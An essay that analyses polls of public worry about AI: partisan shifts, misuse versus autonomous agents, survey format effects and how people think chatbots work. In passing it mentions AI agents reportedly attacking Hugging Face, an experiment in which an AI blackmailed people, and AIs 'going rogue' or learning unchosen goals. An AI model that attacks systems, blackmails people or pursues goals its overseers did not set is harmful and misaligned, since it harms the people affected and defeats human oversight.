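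Between March and September, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Coxon resigned, and Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. Polls this far apart can't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from the effects of the other events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans a set of questions on AI in February and March, then asked a similar number the same questions in June and July. Asking the same questions a third time would give a much better estimate of what changed in the autumn, though it still couldn't isolate the effect of one resignation.

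Worry also grew outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported an increase in Britain in the week of the warnings.

Answers to other repeated questions hardly changed in the year before. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in March 2025 to pick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% picked "concerned". Both figures were the same when YouGov (2026) repeated the question about a year later. Over almost the same period, Quinnipiac recorded its 11-point rise in people expecting more harm than good. Both results can be right, because people who were already concerned can become more so without picking any new words. The share who felt "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%, possibly because fewer people doubted that the technology works.

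Young adults account for some of the change. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that their worry was still rising in the summer of 2026. Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that the shift was sharpest among young people.

### A new political divide

The split between liberals and conservatives is recent. In October 2025, Travis M. found that people's political views did not predict how concerned they were about AI overall. Less than a year later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

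Coxon can't have caused all of this, because part of the split was visible in August. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The national figure had barely changed, so it didn't show these opposite shifts.

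People may have been partly judging whoever was in power. Joe Biden was president during the first survey, and Donald Trump, who has played down the danger and opposed slowing AI, was president during the second. Voters often take cues from politicians they trust, though neither YouGov nor Rutgers tested this explanation. Press coverage does not seem to explain why conservatives were less afraid, since right-leaning outlets in the study of 27 countries mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones.

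The partisan divide is narrower on regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI. In a Politico poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of human extinction from AI.

### People with AI, or AI on its own

A person can fear for human survival without sharing the threat model of Tom, the programmer. Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI were the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

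The two published percentages don't show exactly how many people are both concerned about human survival and more worried about agents than about misuse, but they do limit the number. Of every 100 people polled, 73 are concerned about survival, 27 are not, and 33 are more worried about agents. Even if all 27 who are not concerned about survival are among those 33, the other 6 hold both views, so the overlap is between 6 and 33 people.

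- The overlap is smallest if all 27 unconcerned people are among the 33. That leaves 33 − 27 = 6 who hold both views.
- The overlap is largest if all 33 are among the 73, which gives 33.

Between 6% and 33% of respondents therefore hold both views. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 24% (73% of 33%). The actual figure is probably higher, because people who worry about agents have an obvious reason to worry about survival.

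The same calculation for misuse gives a range of 25% to 52%, so at least a quarter of Americans fear for human survival and also worry more about people misusing AI.

The upper limit is more informative for alignment researchers. Even if all 33 people who put agents first were concerned about survival, they would be only 45% of the 73. More than half of the 73 either considered human misuse the greater danger or didn't choose between the two, so the headline figure of 73% can't be the share of people who have absorbed the argument about misalignment.

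If we count only the 38% who were "very concerned" about survival, the lower limit falls to zero. Quinnipiac has each person's answers to both questions, so a table comparing them would give exact figures instead of these ranges.

The question also makes people choose one danger, which some would rather not do. Tom might worry a great deal about terrorists and only slightly more about agents. Maria, the illustrator, would probably choose humans using AI, as would someone thinking of a dictator or a swindler, so the 52% who chose that answer include people who want very different laws. Coxon's warning is also hard to classify, because he feared the AI and blamed the companies.

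### Lists, rankings and people's own words

Quinnipiac and Politico both named the danger before asking people about it. This meant that people who had never thought about human extinction could still say it concerned them, and many would feel odd saying they weren't concerned about the end of humanity.

In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it, compared with 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. This suggests that some people will express concern about almost any danger a pollster mentions, though it doesn't mean their answers about AI are insincere.

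In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026). Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them and rated how worried they were about each. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue".

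According to Anthropic's summary, every harm worried at least a quarter of people, and only three worried a majority. Rogue AI wasn't one of those three, so its exact figure, which the summary doesn't give, must be between 25% and 50%. This is well below Quinnipiac's 73%. The surveys were about ten months apart, but the format probably explains part of the difference, because people can skip one item in a list of 20 harms but have to answer when asked only about human survival.

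Answers about misinformation show how large this effect might be. In Anthropic's survey, 52% of people were worried about it, while in March 2026 YouGov found 84% concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. YouGov asked about all technology, not just AI, but opinion is unlikely to have changed by 32 points in about three months. The order of the dangers is more reliable than the percentages, and misinformation ranked above any form of AI catastrophe in both surveys.

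Even the ranking of concerns depends on which ones a survey lists. Participants in the study by Travis M. rated 16 concerns. Misinformation came first, followed in order by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. The list included superintelligence and handing more and more decisions to AI, but no item described an AI that pursues the wrong goal. It also left out data centres and harm to children, which soon became prominent subjects in American politics.

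Many of those who worry about job losses are evidently thinking about other people's jobs. In the late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 72% of Americans were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, though some of them were retired or had no job to lose. Anthropic found that the share worried about job losses was nearly ten points higher among postgraduates than among people with no education beyond high school. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of non-users.

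The fear of dependency doesn't seem to come from personal experience either. About a fifth of those who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

The figures are lowest when people rank AI against other issues, at 6% in The Argument's poll. The Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland also found that AI ranked low among their worries, though many expected it to make other things they cared about worse. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might therefore name the economy as their main concern, and the pollster would record nothing about AI.

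| How people answered | Survey | AI catastrophe | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated one named danger | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% concerned about human survival | – |
| Rated several named dangers | YouGov, March 2026 | 41% concerned that a technology will end the human race | 84% concerned about misinformation |
| Flagged harms on a list of 20 | Anthropic, late 2025 | 25% to 50% worried about AI going rogue | 64% worried about job loss |
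| Chose two most important issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | – | 6% chose AI for any reason |

How much people care about an issue can change quickly. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's results, worried that it would take a crisis for people to care more about AI. His colleagues compared AI to abortion, which hurt Republicans far more in the 2022 elections than polls had suggested before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

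Open questions avoid suggesting an answer. When YouGov had an AI interviewer ask British people open questions about AI, 32% raised misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social effects. One man over 55 complained about manipulated news and predicted that "it will all end in chaos". People who strongly dislike AI may have refused to be interviewed by one, so the sample could underrepresent them.

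In answer to a question from the Existential Risk Observatory, 34% of Americans named AI. The question was only partly open because it brought up the end of the world, so the answers show what people think of after that prompt.

Poll percentages can leave out how much people's worries about AI differ. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a few people about the issues in the AP-NORC poll. Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and pictured driverless lorries on the motorway all day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI at work, worried about children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, feared that AI would make people lazy,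 but the speed of its development didn't really bother her.

Theusch has two dangers in mind. The first is detailed enough to include a specific road, the I-35. The second comes from a film and doesn't include a reason for the robots' attack. A pollster who asked him about human survival might record the second and miss the first, which he thinks about more.

### One worry or sixteen?

People who fear one thing about AI tend to fear the others. Travis M. asked participants to rate each of 16 concerns from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned", then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a smaller number of attitudes behind many answers. One general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings.

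The correlations explain where that half comes from. A correlation of 0 means that one answer gives no clue to another, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The average correlation between any two of the 16 concerns was 0.48. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the general factor's share would be:

(1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 = 0.51

The 1 stands for a concern's correlation with itself and the 15 for the other concerns. The two findings are therefore nearly the same fact, and neither is independent evidence for the other.

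The result means someone who is very worried about fake videos is also more likely than average to worry about armed drones, though the two dangers have little in common. A pollster who asks only about extinction therefore partly measures people's general feelings about AI. The rise among liberals could reflect new beliefs about superintelligence, or a growing dislike of AI companies that makes every danger seem worse.

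The general factor could also come from how people fill in surveys. Some habitually choose high numbers, and others stay near the middle. Sixteen questions in a row with the same five answer options would turn such habits into a general factor even if people had no general opinion about AI. Adding questions about a few unrelated worries, such as earthquakes or food poisoning, would help show how much of the factor is about AI.

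If the factor reflects a real attitude, media coverage could raise fear of extinction even if it never mentions extinction. Someone who watches ten videos about deepfakes might become warier of AI in general, then tell a pollster that they fear for human survival. One of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed hints of a similar spillover in the other direction, from worry about catastrophe to worry about immediate harms.

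People distinguished between dangers, and they were much less concerned about AI systems themselves suffering than about any other danger on the list.

### How people think chatbots work

People's ideas about what AI is limit which threat models make sense to them. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 Americans factual questions about chatbots. Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how they do it.

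| What a chatbot does when someone asks it a question | Share who chose this |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

The second answer is correct. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so 28% is barely better than chance. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Respondents did similarly poorly on a question about chatbots that Battiston and colleagues asked.

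The most common mistake is understandable, because many chatbots do search the web before replying, and YouGov found in June 2025 that 48% of Americans had used AI to look up the answer to a question. People may have been describing how they use a chatbot rather than how it produces sentences.

A mistake about training matters more for alignment. Asked how AI learned to write, 39% correctly said it had read huge amounts of text, but 33% thought programmers had written down rules. Someone who believes that would have trouble making sense of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, because they wouldn't expect an AI to learn a goal nobody chose. If an AI only follows rules that people wrote, then either a programmer told it to blackmail or somebody made a mistake, and the remedy is to find the bad rule and delete it. Someone who thinks AI looks up answers in a database would have the same trouble,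 since a database doesn't have goals at all.

This might help explain why more people worry about humans using AI than about autonomous agents. It's only a guess, because Quinnipiac didn't ask people how AI works and Mishra didn't compare the factual answers with people's fears. Knowing the right answer could also make someone less worried, since a person who has learned that a chatbot predicts words may decide it is too simple to threaten anybody.

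People often feel they understand more than this. In March 2025, 67% told CBS News (2025) that they had a good understanding of what AI is. A year later, 45% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about it. Much of the gap is probably because CBS offered two answers, yes or no, and Quinnipiac offered four levels. The Rutgers survey also found a difference between what people knew about AI and what they thought they knew.

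It is hard to say whether knowing more about AI calms people or frightens them. Travis M. found no relationship between concern and how much people said they knew. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Both studies relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge.

Polls conflict on whether people who use AI more are more worried about it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. By late 2025, people who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on Anthropic's list. Frequent users in 2023 were probably unusual in following AI closely and having heard the warnings, whereas many later ones were office workers whose employers provided a chatbot.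 The two surveys also asked about AI's dangers differently.

### What people mean by "AI"

Poll results can differ because people have different kinds of AI in mind. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they were thinking of when they answered. Most pictured tools such as ChatGPT. Others thought of search engines, fitness trackers or medical software, and some imagined a future technology unlike anything they use.

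What mattered more was whether they had considered only themselves or also society.

| What people considered | Share of the sample | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

If the second group grew to half the sample and nothing else changed, overall agreement would fall from 50% to about 46%, even though nobody had changed their opinion of AI. A month of news about layoffs or rogue agents could cause this drop just by leading more people to think about society.

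But the interviewer asked its questions after people had answered, so some may have been justifying what they had already said. A person who dislikes AI can easily mention surveillance when asked to explain. Second Raven also conducts this kind of interview, so it has a reason to find ordinary polls inadequate. In a fairer test, half the participants would be told before answering to think about their own lives, and the other half to think about the country. The two groups would probably answer differently, since participants in the study by Travis M. worried more about society than about their own lives.

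*Method, Mind, and Morality* offers a way to sort these different ideas of AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 people who work in AI, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023, and used a computer model to find common topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three debates that shape how people think about AI. The first, about method, is whether engineers design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge from huge amounts of data and computing power. The second, about mind, is whether AI is a tool or something closer to a person. The third is about morality, particularly whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

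The study shows which of the debates pollsters have neglected, but not how many people take each side, because it didn't survey the public. Politico, CBS, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac all asked about pace. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between humans and autonomous agents, which touches on the debate about mind because an AI that acts for itself is more than a tool. Polls about danger rarely ask about method, such as how AI learned to write, even though the argument about misalignment starts with method.

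The professionals, too, described difficulty deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. This is the part of a threat model that identifies the cause. If people who build AI struggle with it, a pollster can hardly expect a clear answer from someone who has heard one news report.

### Newsletters, creators and fear

No published poll appears to compare the fears of people who read AI newsletters, or watch creators' videos about AI, with those of people who don't. The closest evidence is an autumn 2025 survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found that social media, traditional news and science communicators were among their main sources of information about AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, but its data would be more useful if it published support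 for a pause by respondents' main source of information.

Even if people who learned about AI from TikTok turned out to be more worried, that wouldn't show that TikTok had worried them. Age could explain the difference, because TikTok's news audience is young, and Ortutay and Sanders report that adults under 30 are more concerned about AI's speed than those over 60.

A hypothetical example can show how far age alone could explain a link between getting news on TikTok and worrying about AI. It has 100 young adults and 100 people over 65, who get news on TikTok at the rates Pew found for their age groups. In this example, 60% of the young adults and 40% of the older people are worried, and TikTok has no effect on either group.

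| | Young | Old | Total | Worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get news on TikTok | 39 | 4 | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Don't | 61 | 96 | 157 | 75 | 48% |

TikTok users appear ten points more worried, even though the videos had no effect on their worry. Newsletters could also appear to make readers more worried about job losses even if they have no effect, because graduates are more likely to get news from newsletters and people with more education worry more about job losses.

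A pollster could correct for age and education by comparing people who are alike in both. That wouldn't correct for whether people were already worried when they subscribed to a newsletter. TikTok may likewise recommend more videos about extinction to people who already stop to watch them.

It would help to ask the same people about their reading habits and their fears before and after an event like the resignation. Researchers could also offer free subscriptions to a random half of them and see whether the offer changed what they feared. Without something like this, a pollster can't tell whether a worried respondent has been reading Zvi Mowshowitz for years or saw one post by Coxon.
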